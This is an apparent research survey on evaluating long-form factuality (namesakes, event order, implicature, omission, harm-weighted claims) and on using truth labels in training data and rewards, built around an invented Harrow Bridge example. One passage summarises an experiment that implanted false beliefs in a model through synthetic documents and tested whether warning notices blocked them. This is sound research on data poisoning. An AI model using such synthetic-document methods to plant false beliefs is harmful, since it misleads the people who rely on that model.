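A is the set of all claims in the text y, A<sub>i</sub> is one group of those claims, and C<sub>i</sub> is the page matched to that group. One biography of the explorer John Hemming included the school of one namesake and the physics degree of another. It scored 100 per cent on FActScore and 71 per cent on D-FActScore.

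To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. Models wrote a biography for each name from five retrieved passages, which could be about different people. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
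| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences from the passages, but it did worse when the claims all had to be about the same person. These models date from 2023, and ChatGPT already kept namesakes apart fairly well, so the result is more useful for judging scoring methods than for judging current models.

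A better rewriting step could catch the same error. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of somebody, but "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" is false. Adding a description is risky when the description may be wrong, as with the two Harrow Bridges, but here it makes the mistake visible.

Chiang and Lee exclude false causal claims. Their example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but the sentence also states that one caused the other, so a splitter that kept "because" would produce a false claim that the verifier could detect.

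### True events in the wrong order

A misleading order of events is harder to detect, because a writer can suggest it without a word like "because" or "then". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. If a retelling mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

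The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 source texts, either television transcripts or passages from books, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new account in the shuffled order, adding one event at a time. Difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that are out of order. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, of which 36 to 40 would be reversed at the easiest level and three to six at the hardest.

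The scores below give the chance that a method rates an accurate summary above a deceptive one, so 50 is guessing.

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

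Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates events from lasting facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and multiplies the share of supported events by a score for their order. If a text has eight events and two lasting facts, all true, but 35 per cent of the event pairs are reversed, DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.72, while FActScore would give it 1.

This is a large improvement on FActScore, but only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text, and slightly worse at the hardest level. The test's program shuffled events at random, whereas a person who wanted to shift blame would move one or two events that matter. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to present each event as happening after the previous ones, so some accounts may state the false order outright. The evaluation includes no models from after early 2025, and stronger models may do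 much better when reading the whole text.

### What a sentence suggests

Linguists use the philosopher Paul Grice's term "implicature" for something a speaker suggests without stating. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives this example: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her."

A speaker might say that John had a fight with Marilyn and that he decided to break up with her. Listeners normally assume that a speaker tells events in order and has a reason for mentioning them together, so they conclude that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John had made up his mind a week before the fight, both stated claims are true but the conclusion is false.

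The speaker could have added "though he had already made up his mind before the fight" without contradicting anything, so the sentence only suggested the order and did not state it. A splitter therefore doesn't have to keep the order, and the two separate claims about John no longer suggest one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, likewise notes that splitting a text can preserve its truth but lose its implicatures.

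Even a logically valid inference can suggest something false. Suppose we know only that tariffs on France will rise by 10 per cent. It follows that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will rise by 10 per cent. But Chan and colleagues point out that anyone who reads this will think other countries may face the increase, though there is no evidence that they will.

### Detecting a misleading omission

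The Harrow Bridge brochure misleads mainly by what it leaves out. But every text leaves things out, so a detector can't count every omission as an error. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorted omissions in news into eight types. One of them, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in fake news.

An omission misleads if the missing fact would change what readers conclude. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's e-census. The claim left out that the government would supply them. Newer detectors look directly for the change in readers' conclusions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares what a reader would take from a news preview with what they would take from the full article. Its system, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, matched or outperformed one with 235 billion. *Latent Causal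 Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as text and uses it to judge the article. Both methods need something to compare the text with, and a random web page in a training corpus may not come with a fuller account.

In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) tested how well models perform without the evidence. The dataset has 2,216 public messages, mostly from politicians and social media, that fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators recorded what a reader would probably conclude from each message and what the evidence supports. One post gave accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies but said little about the pandemic and temporary relief payments, encouraging readers to credit Trump's policies and blame Biden's.

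Fabrication or alteration was the main fault in only 16 per cent of the faulty messages, compared with 25 per cent for unsupported inference and 18 per cent for omission. The other 84 per cent were not all literally true, however, because exaggeration was the second most common fault.

Five models received each message with a short description of its context and wrote what readers would conclude from it. Depending on the model, between 84 and 97 per cent of these answers fully matched the reference, and Claude Fable 5 did best. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the context could reveal the answer. For example, the description for a governor's post about credit card debt included the fact that he was criticising Biden's economic policies.

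The models did much worse at naming the fault. Claude Fable 5 again did best, with an average F1 of 0.52 across the categories. It scored 0.39 on messages that were not misleading, and the other four models scored between 0.03 and 0.18. That category had only 63 messages, so the dataset can't show how often a model would raise false alarms on ordinary text. A developer would need to measure that before running such a detector on a corpus.

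### A further claim or a label for the passage

A developer who knows what the brochure suggests can add the suggestion as a fourth claim, "The inspectors found the bridge safe", and label it false. Or the developer can leave the claims unchanged and label the whole passage "misleading".

| Method | Result for the brochure |
|---|---|
| Stated claims only | 3 of 3 true |
| Suggestion added as another claim | 3 of 4 true |
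| Suggestion listed separately | Stated: 3 of 3 true; implied: 0 of 1 true |
| One label for the passage | Misleading |

Writing the suggestion out gives the verifier something to check and lets other people dispute it. Chan and colleagues propose automating this. A model lists the conclusions readers are likely to draw, a verifier checks them, and the original claim's score is the share that pass. The score therefore depends on the length of the list. If one conclusion is false, the score is 67 per cent in a list of three and 90 per cent in a list of ten. The model may also invent conclusions that no reader would draw, which would then count against the author.

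Labeling the whole passage avoids attributing to the writer a claim the text doesn't make, and it suits texts whose slant comes from many small choices. But the label doesn't identify what is wrong, so two annotators can agree on "misleading" for different reasons, and nobody can correct the text from the label alone.

The third row of the table seems best. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a dataset of inferences, already labels implied and stated content differently. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify puts implied details in brackets because they are less reliable than stated ones. A "misleading" label could then require at least one false written suggestion.

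Each suggestion needs a link to the passage as well as to a sentence, because the same sentence can suggest different things in different passages. In the brochure, "It has never been closed for repairs" suggests that the bridge never needed any. In the *Harrow Gazette*, where it follows a sarcastic remark about rust, the same sentence suggests that the bridge was neglected.

### "Half true" and the net impression

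Fact-checkers have long rated statements as wholes. The American site PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". An early version of its criteria defined a "Half True" statement as one that is "accurate but leaves out important details" or takes things out of context. The brochure fits this definition. A later version replaced "accurate" with "partially accurate", so the rating now also covers statements that are partly wrong.

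PolitiFact rates a statement "Mostly False" if it contains an element of truth but "ignores critical facts that would give a different ...". The brochure could get this rating too, if the inspectors' verdict is a critical fact and not just an important detail. A developer who converted "Mostly False" into "false" would then label three true sentences false. PolitiFact renamed the rating from "Barely True" without changing its definition, partly because politicians had used the old name to make their statements look more credible.

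At PolitiFact, a reporter recommends a rating and three editors vote on it. An editor told the American Press Institute that the three sometimes disagree over "half true" and "mostly true". In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale. Combining ratings from many organisations is harder still. The collection Yi drew from has 24,869 different rating labels from 1,007 organisations, though some must be translations of one another.

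The US Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement by the "net impression" it leaves on consumers who act reasonably. If that impression is false and likely to affect what they buy, the advertisement is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true. Kraft, for instance, truthfully advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and stressed the calcium, but about 30 per cent of the milk's calcium was lost in processing. The Commission found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992.

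The Commission turns the impression an advertisement gives into a specific claim and checks that claim. It can rely on its own reading when the implied claim is reasonably clear, and otherwise it can survey consumers. An advertisement counts as making the claim if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would understand it that way. This threshold is a policy choice, and requiring a larger share of consumers would mean classifying fewer advertisements as deceptive. For training labels, the procedure has a clear advantage over a rating because it produces a claim that others can check.

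### When one false claim outweighs twenty true ones

Suppose a medical answer contains twenty true but minor details and one dangerously wrong dose. If every claim counts equally, it scores 95 per cent. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* tests a stricter rule. A model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, and the answer fails if any vital claim lacks support. For questions with a single answer, this rule rejected 90 per cent of responses whose key fact had been changed. It also rejected 45 per cent of unaltered responses, though some of those may have contained real errors.

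In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) weight claims in veterinary answers by the harm they could do if wrong. Each claim gets a harm grade w from 1 to 5 and a weight of w<sup>2.426</sup>. They chose the exponent so that grade 5 claims would carry half the total weight if all five grades were equally common. The criterion is neat, but nothing in veterinary medicine requires it.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) give mild, moderate and severe errors in medical advice weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights partly because the resulting rankings were stable. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which scores simulated patients in mental health interviews, caps the score at 2 out of 5 if there is a single severe error, however much else is right.

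The table applies these rules to the medical answer, with the lowest weight for each detail and the highest for the dose.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| All claims equal | 95% |
| Harm grade, exponent 1 | 80% |
| Weights of 1 and 24 | 45% |
| Harm grade, exponent 2.426 | 29% |
| Harm grade, exponent 3 | 14% |
| Cap for a severe error | 2 out of 5 |
| Fail if any vital claim is wrong | Fail |

Such differences matter less for ranking. Kartáč and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 3, and the match between the models' scores and the experts' barely changed. Dropping the weights also made little difference when the score was a percentage, and the weights helped only when the score was the total amount of unsupported harm. But the exponent would determine whether a filter with a fixed cutoff, such as 50 per cent, kept or discarded the medical answer.

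The grades are also less reliable than the truth labels. Agreement among Kartáč and colleagues' veterinary experts was 0.62 on whether the sources supported a claim, but only 0.47 on how harmful the claim would be if wrong. *MAD-Fact* avoids human grades by weighting a claim by how many reference answers from other models mention it. But a rare and serious side effect that only one answer mentions would get the lowest weight.

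Weighting the stated claims cannot reveal a missing one. When *All Claims Are Equal* removed the key fact from single-answer responses, the average FActScore rose from 82.6 to 82.8 per cent. In Wu and colleagues' study, omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. To find them, the researchers needed a specialist-graded list of what good advice would include for each case. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds such lists automatically from reference material and gives important facts more weight. An arbitrary web page has no obvious list of what it should have included.

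How much an error matters also depends on the reader. *TeleMedBench* (2026) grades medical errors by whether a patient who acted on them would suffer foreseeable harm, which assumes the reader is a patient. A driver cares far more about whether the Harrow Bridge is safe than about when it opened, but a historian might care only about the date. Since a training corpus has no single reader, it makes sense to store the truth labels unweighted, keep any harm grades in a separate field, and choose the weights when somebody uses the data.

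## Truth labels in the text a model is trained on

A label affects a model only if it changes what the model learns from the text. Training reduces the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting each token (a word or part of a word). A developer can drop text labelled false, exclude it from the loss, put a tag before it, add information about its source, or rewrite it from approved claims.

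The table applies these methods to the first sentence of the Harrow Bridge passage, which has the wrong traffic figure.

| Method | Units it can use | The first sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Document, paragraph or sentence | Nothing |
| Masking from the loss | Any, down to one word | Unchanged, but the model gets no training in predicting "40,000" |
| Masking and hiding | Any, down to one word | The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries (hidden) vehicles a day. |
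| Tagging | Document, sentence or claim | True: The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. False: The Harrow Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day. |
| Adding the source | Usually a document | Harrow Gazette, 4 May 2026: the original sentence |
| Rewriting | Claim | The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. |

### Dropping and masking

Dropping a sentence can make the text around it unclear. Without its first sentence, the Harrow Bridge passage would begin "Mayor Ellis said last week that it is perfectly safe", and nothing would show what "it" refers to. Dropping a single claim usually leaves a fragment, so the developer has to rewrite the rest of the sentence.

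Masking leaves the surrounding words intact. The model still reads the false words, but they don't count towards the loss:

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t, P is the probability the model gives it, and m<sub>t</sub> is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for all others. Training no longer rewards the model for predicting "40,000", but the figure can still affect its predictions of later words. If the next sentence said that heavy traffic had worn out the deck, the model could learn to associate the bridge with heavy traffic. Replacing the figure with a hidden marker prevents this, but leaves a gap in the text.

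Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared these methods on medical text. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to keep them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. With medical tokens hidden, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With medical documents dropped instead, it was as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. In smaller models, filtering tokens also harmed knowledge of biology less than dropping documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

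Hiding tokens also removed more medical knowledge than masking them. When Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on medical text again, the model with hidden tokens needed about four times as much text as the model with masked tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with masked tokens had probably still learned something from the masked words, because they affected its predictions of the words after them.

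False claims are harder to filter than medical text. A classifier can recognise medical words from their context, but nothing in "carries 40,000 vehicles a day" shows that the figure is wrong. Filtering a claim also doesn't teach the model that it is false. Rathi and Radford trained the model with hidden tokens to refuse medical questions. They suggest this was easy because the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and they contrast it with toxic text, whose words also appear in harmless sentences. False claims are similar to toxic text because they use the same words as true claims.

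Labelling errors made the filters less effective. A weak classifier could still work well if it removed more text and the model had enough training. For truth labels, this would mean removing doubtful claims as well as those labelled false, which would lose some true ones.

### Tags before sentences

Tagging keeps the unwanted text but marks it. In an early experiment, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used automatic scores to put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence of ordinary text or each line of computer code. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on all of it. To get good text from a trained model, they gave it the "good" tag and let it continue.

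Tags reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. They also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. The tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on most tests of language ability, but were worse at writing working code. Tagging throughout pretraining was more effective than training normally and introducing tags later. The scores for leaks of personal information, where lower is better, were 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively.

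Korbak and colleagues report that tags on sentences or lines worked substantially better than tags on whole documents. They also tried dropping documents with bad average scores. This was often the second-best method for reducing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. The filter dropped whole documents while the tags marked single sentences or lines, so the comparison can't show whether tagging a bad sentence is better than dropping it.

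Another of their methods, unlikelihood training, keeps bad text in the data but teaches the model to avoid it. For each token in a bad sentence, training tries to increase

α log(1 − P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This term grows as the model gives the token a lower probability. The method greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two tasks. With truth labels, it would be risky to use the sentence as the unit. In the first Harrow Bridge sentence, the penalty would also apply to "opened in 1931", which is true. A label on "40,000" alone would avoid this.

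None of these tasks concerned truth. The wording of a toxic sentence usually shows that it is toxic, so a model can learn what the "bad" tag means and apply it to sentences it has never seen. It can't learn to recognise a wrong traffic figure this way, because the tag "false" rules out only one figure for one bridge. The model needs another source to learn the correct figure.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a more recent form of tagging that divides documents into segments of 128 tokens, regardless of where sentences end. A document of 280 tokens becomes two full segments and one of 24. Segments of fixed length are convenient for computation but don't suit truth labels. The whole Harrow Bridge passage would probably fit in one segment and get one label. In a longer text, a boundary could separate "carries" from "40,000 vehicles".

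### How a model learns to trust a tag

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from the text that follows it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with tags that had no meaning at the start. The experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and random aliases for famous people. Each "definition" consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, in that order, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

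The first stage of training mixed definitions with questions and answers about the aliases. One tag marked reliable definitions, so if a definition with that tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. The other tag marked unreliable definitions, such as one identifying abc as Socrates when the answers about abc fitted someone else, for example by placing abc in the United Kingdom. The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through the aliases.

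The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases for new people. The researchers then asked the model about these aliases. The model used definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable tag, even though all the definitions in the second stage were correct and training no longer rewarded the distinction. For example, the model was less likely to answer that qwe was a scientist if the definition of qwe as Marie Curie had the unreliable tag.

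The difference was small but statistically clear, and the model did not ignore the unreliable tag. In the first stage, its answers about aliases with unreliable definitions were slightly worse than those about aliases with no definition, so it had learned some of the false information.

When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted those wrong definitions. A false claim that a verifier mistakenly labels "true" could therefore do more harm than the same claim without a label.

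Plain words did not work perfectly either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version with only the second stage and replaced the tags with "is" and "is not". When they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but it showed no such advantage on questions about facts such as the country where the person lived. The main experiment also had the unexplained result that, on direct questions about names, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one.

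The effect appeared in models with at least about a billion parameters and grew with size. It may occur because the first stage put the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improved its answers to related questions. Measurements of how each example would change the model supported this, but did not establish why it happens.

Word order also mattered. The clearest effects required the name to come last, which fits other evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A probe could identify which tag had accompanied an alias only when the tag came after the alias. This makes sense because a model learns to predict each word from earlier ones, so it learns to predict a tag from an alias only if the alias comes first.

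Training a model on "False: The Harrow Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day" teaches it to write a false claim after the tag "false". Putting the label after the claim, as in "The Harrow Bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day: false", teaches it to give a verdict on a claim it has read. A developer who wants both abilities should include both orders.

### One label for a whole document

A warning at the top of a document takes less work to add than a tag on each claim, but it can have surprisingly little effect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The documents averaged about 500 tokens and included news articles, academic papers and textbook extracts.

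The researchers then repeated the training with a notice at the top of each document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of the false story and specified which parts were false. These notices reduced the model's agreement with obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its agreement with plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which said that the document came from "Makebelievistan", worked no better on the plausible claims.

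The model could recognise the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But it was still trained to predict the documents' words, and learning the false story helps with that whether or not a warning comes first. This may explain why the result differed from that of the alias experiment, where treating the two tags differently helped the model predict the answers to the questions.

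Instructions to pretend worked better. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers based on those facts. They suggest that the model had learned the false facts as part of a role. Similar instructions at the top of documents helped less. A developer who keeps fiction and false text in a corpus should therefore test whether a label changes the model's later answers, not just whether the model can explain the label.

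Source information is another kind of document label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The last 10 per cent uses documents without domains, because a model trained only on documents with domains performs worse when the domains are missing.

With truth labels, if the untagged documents in this last stage still contained false claims, the model would finish its training by learning them as ordinary text. To avoid this, the developer would need to use only text that had passed the checks, or keep the tags and supply a "true" tag whenever somebody uses the model.

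Metadata doesn't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed metadata, such as a URL or a fine-grained quality score, made training faster, but coarse metadata made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to control exactly what the metadata revealed, and found that training with metadata made a model worse at inferring the same information from a short text. Truth tags might similarly make a model worse at recognising errors, because it has less need to learn to do so if "false" always appears before an error.

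A domain name also gives every claim on a website the same label, while LawZero's Scientist AI would estimate the truth of each claim separately.

### Distance between a label and its claim

Citation experiments, in which the label is the title of the document that a fact came from, test distance more directly. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted models to name their sources from memory. They trained Qwen2.5 7B further on documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and arXiv, along with invented documents that it could not have seen. They put the titles in different places and then trained the model to answer questions with citations.

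The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct. The four tests use Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and the invented documents.

| Where the titles appeared | Wikipedia | Web pages | Papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each chunk of 768 tokens | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| After each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After whole documents and some shorter parts | 22.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
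| In added questions and answers | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Moving the title next to each fact improved results on web pages, made almost no difference on papers and invented documents, and made results worse on Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues think repeating titles so often made the text less fluent. The big improvement came from adding questions and answers. Some questions gave the model a title and asked about the document's contents. Others required it to combine facts from several documents and cite each one.

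The added text was seven times as long as the original documents, but quantity doesn't fully explain the gain. Repeating the original documents raised the model's success at naming a title when given the full text from 27.0 to 74.6 per cent, but lowered its success at naming the source of its own answers from 7.8 to 6.0 per cent. The model could memorise which title followed a particular text without learning to connect the title with the fact when the fact was worded differently. Paraphrasing the facts helped, though less than the questions and answers did.

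Truth labels could fail in the same way. A model might learn that "false" goes with one sentence about the Harrow Bridge but still repeat the traffic figure in different words. A developer could reduce this risk by attaching the label to several paraphrases and adding questions whose answers depend on the label. However, a title identifies one document among thousands, whereas a truth label has only a few possible values.

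| Study | Label | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" or "bad" | Tags on whole documents or on each sentence or line |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Reliable or unreliable tag | Word order within a short definition |
| Slocum and colleagues | Notice that the text is false | Wording, and in conversations, whether the notice began the question or the answer |
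| Huang and colleagues | Document title | Distance, from the end of a chunk to directly after each fact |

Only Huang and colleagues moved the same label from the end of a long chunk to a position beside each fact. Korbak and colleagues changed how much text each tag covered, which also changed the distance between tag and claim. The experiment with aliases always kept the tag and the claim within the same few words, so it did not test longer distances. Slocum and colleagues put their notices at the start of a document or message and did not compare them with a tag beside each false sentence. In conversations, a notice at the start of the question worked slightly better than one at the start of the answer, but neither affected belief in plausible claims.

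Tagging each claim makes sense for passages that mix true and false claims, regardless of how far a tag is from the claim it describes, because one label can't fit both. A document tag suits a novel or an invented story better, because the label describes the whole text.

### Removing claims and merging the rest

A developer can also remove false claims instead of tagging them, and have a model write a new text from the rest. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this in supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on examples of good answers. The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

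Each model wrote ten answers to every prompt. Another model split the answers into atomic claims, a filter rejected some of the claims, and a third model merged the rest into a new answer. Merging avoids the fragments that deletion leaves. If the filter rejected every claim, the training answer became a refusal, such as saying that the model didn't know much about the person.

The researchers compared two filters. One used a verifier to check each claim against a Wikipedia page. The other used a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was supported. The researchers describe the probe's predictions as the model's beliefs, although they trained the probe on the verifier's labels for a separate set of people.

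The table gives the percentage of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia's claims | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's claims, chosen at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's claims that Wikipedia supported | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's claims that the probe accepted | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

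Models trained on the probe's selections were more accurate than those trained on the verifier's, even though the probe's selections contained more unsupported claims. This is probably because training on true but unfamiliar claims teaches a model to make statements about things it doesn't know, while training on claims it already treats as true teaches it to stay within its knowledge. Claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be shorter and less detailed. The probe's advantage was generally largest for rarer subjects, and training on one kind of text improved accuracy on the others.

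Some of the improvement came from writing less. Random selection alone raised Mistral's score from 29.6 to 53.4 per cent. Length doesn't explain the differences between the filters, because the researchers gave every version the same number of claims per training answer. With the probe as the filter, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and its refusals rose from 1 to 29 per cent of requests. The average number of supported claims in a biography fell from about 19 to 8. The probe's advantage over the verifier disappeared for Llama 2's plot summaries, where the scores were 59.2 and 59.1 per cent.

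This filter is therefore suited to teaching an existing model when to make a claim. During pretraining, it would discard true claims the model hadn't learned yet and could keep common mistakes the model had already learned. A developer who wants to teach new facts needs evidence from outside the model.

### Choosing the facts before writing the text

A more thorough kind of rewriting starts by extracting facts from the text. In *AFCS* (atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. A model checked each fact against the text it came from, then used the accepted facts to write summaries, paraphrases, continuations of existing text, and questions with answers.

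In Wang and colleagues' method, a model writes each piece of text to express a chosen fact and can use the nearby text for context. When a model rewrites a whole passage, it isn't told which facts to include, and it often omits minor names, table rows and exact dates. Wang and colleagues found that their text explicitly stated 85 per cent of a sample of facts from the articles, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for two methods that rewrite passages.

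They then compared units by giving the same 7-billion-parameter model 20 billion tokens of further training on each kind of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and PopQA.

| Unit used to write the text | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.63 | 23.06 |
| Relation between two things | 3.85 | 25.10 |
| Paragraph | 4.52 | 26.35 |
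| Chunk | 4.21 | 27.43 |
| Fact | 5.63 | 29.80 |
| Fact, without checking | 5.49 | 29.77 |

Single facts worked best, but checking them made little difference. The source was Wikipedia, and 94.1 per cent of a sample of the extracted facts were correct according to the articles, so the filter had few errors to remove. On forum posts or advertisements, a filter would also have to compare claims with outside evidence. The experiment is good evidence for using facts as the unit when writing training text, but it barely tests the value of truth labels.

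The improvement was also uneven. On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the model trained on the fact-based text scored nearly 6 points higher than one trained on text from one of the passage-rewriting methods. On questions about the most popular subjects, it scored 49.9 per cent, down from 50.6 before the extra training. Wang and colleagues also replaced 5 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token training mixture with their text. The average score on twelve general tests rose from 68.24 to 69.33, although scores on five fell.

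Writing new text from extracted facts avoids broken sentences but discards the author's argument, tone and order. The extracted facts can include conditionals and reported speech, so a careful extractor could record that a claim was only supposed or reported. Errors do more harm than in ordinary text because the method can restate one fact in several forms. If the extractor dropped the attribution to the mayor, the claim that the bridge is safe might appear as fact in a summary, a paraphrase and the answer to a question.

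## Truth labels as rewards

Developers can also use truth labels to reward or penalise a model's own answers, with a verifier supplying the verdicts.

Most recent work does this with reinforcement learning, often using a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Its "advantage" is

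A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it if the advantage is negative. One wrong date can therefore count against a page of correct text, unless the developer directs the signal to particular sentences or words.

### Three designs applied to one response

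Suppose a model answers a question about the Harrow Bridge as follows:

> The Harrow Bridge has never been closed for repairs. It opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day. Inspectors have rated it unsafe.

Only the traffic figure is wrong, so the second sentence is false and three of the four claims are true. The table shows how many of the 24 words each design would reward, penalise or ignore.

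| Unit that gets the signal | Rewarded | Penalised | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, if the group averages 60% true claims | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole response, if the group averages 90% | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Sentence | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Claim | 18 | 5 ("carries 40,000 vehicles a day") | 1 ("and") |
| Wrong words within a claim | 18 | 1 ("40,000") | 5 |

If the whole response gets one score, the same wrong figure can be rewarded or penalised, depending on what else the model wrote for that prompt. A score for each sentence always penalises the figure, but also penalises the correct opening date in the same sentence. Applying each claim's verdict only to the words that state it avoids penalising the date, but still discourages "vehicles a day", which a correct answer would also need. The last row refines the claim design to avoid this.

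### Preference training, from responses to sentences

The case for smaller units predates most of these methods. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued that a single reward is too sparse a signal for a long text, and that people struggle to compare two texts that each have several kinds of fault. It proposed feedback that locates each error and gives its type.

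Human labels are expensive, so *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) replaced them with automatic rankings of responses, based on an outside knowledge source or on a model's own confidence. It then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The training significantly increased the share of correct claims on new topics.

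But the preferred response usually contains some false sentences, and DPO makes those more likely as well. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed them from the calculation. An annotator model called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence in several responses, and the responses with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences form a pair. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β(M<sub>w</sub> − M<sub>l</sub>))

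M<sub>w</sub> is the sum of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over only the true sentences in the preferred response, and M<sub>l</sub> is the corresponding sum over only the false sentences in the rejected response. Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a sentence, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability the original model assigned to it, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how far the model may move from the original.

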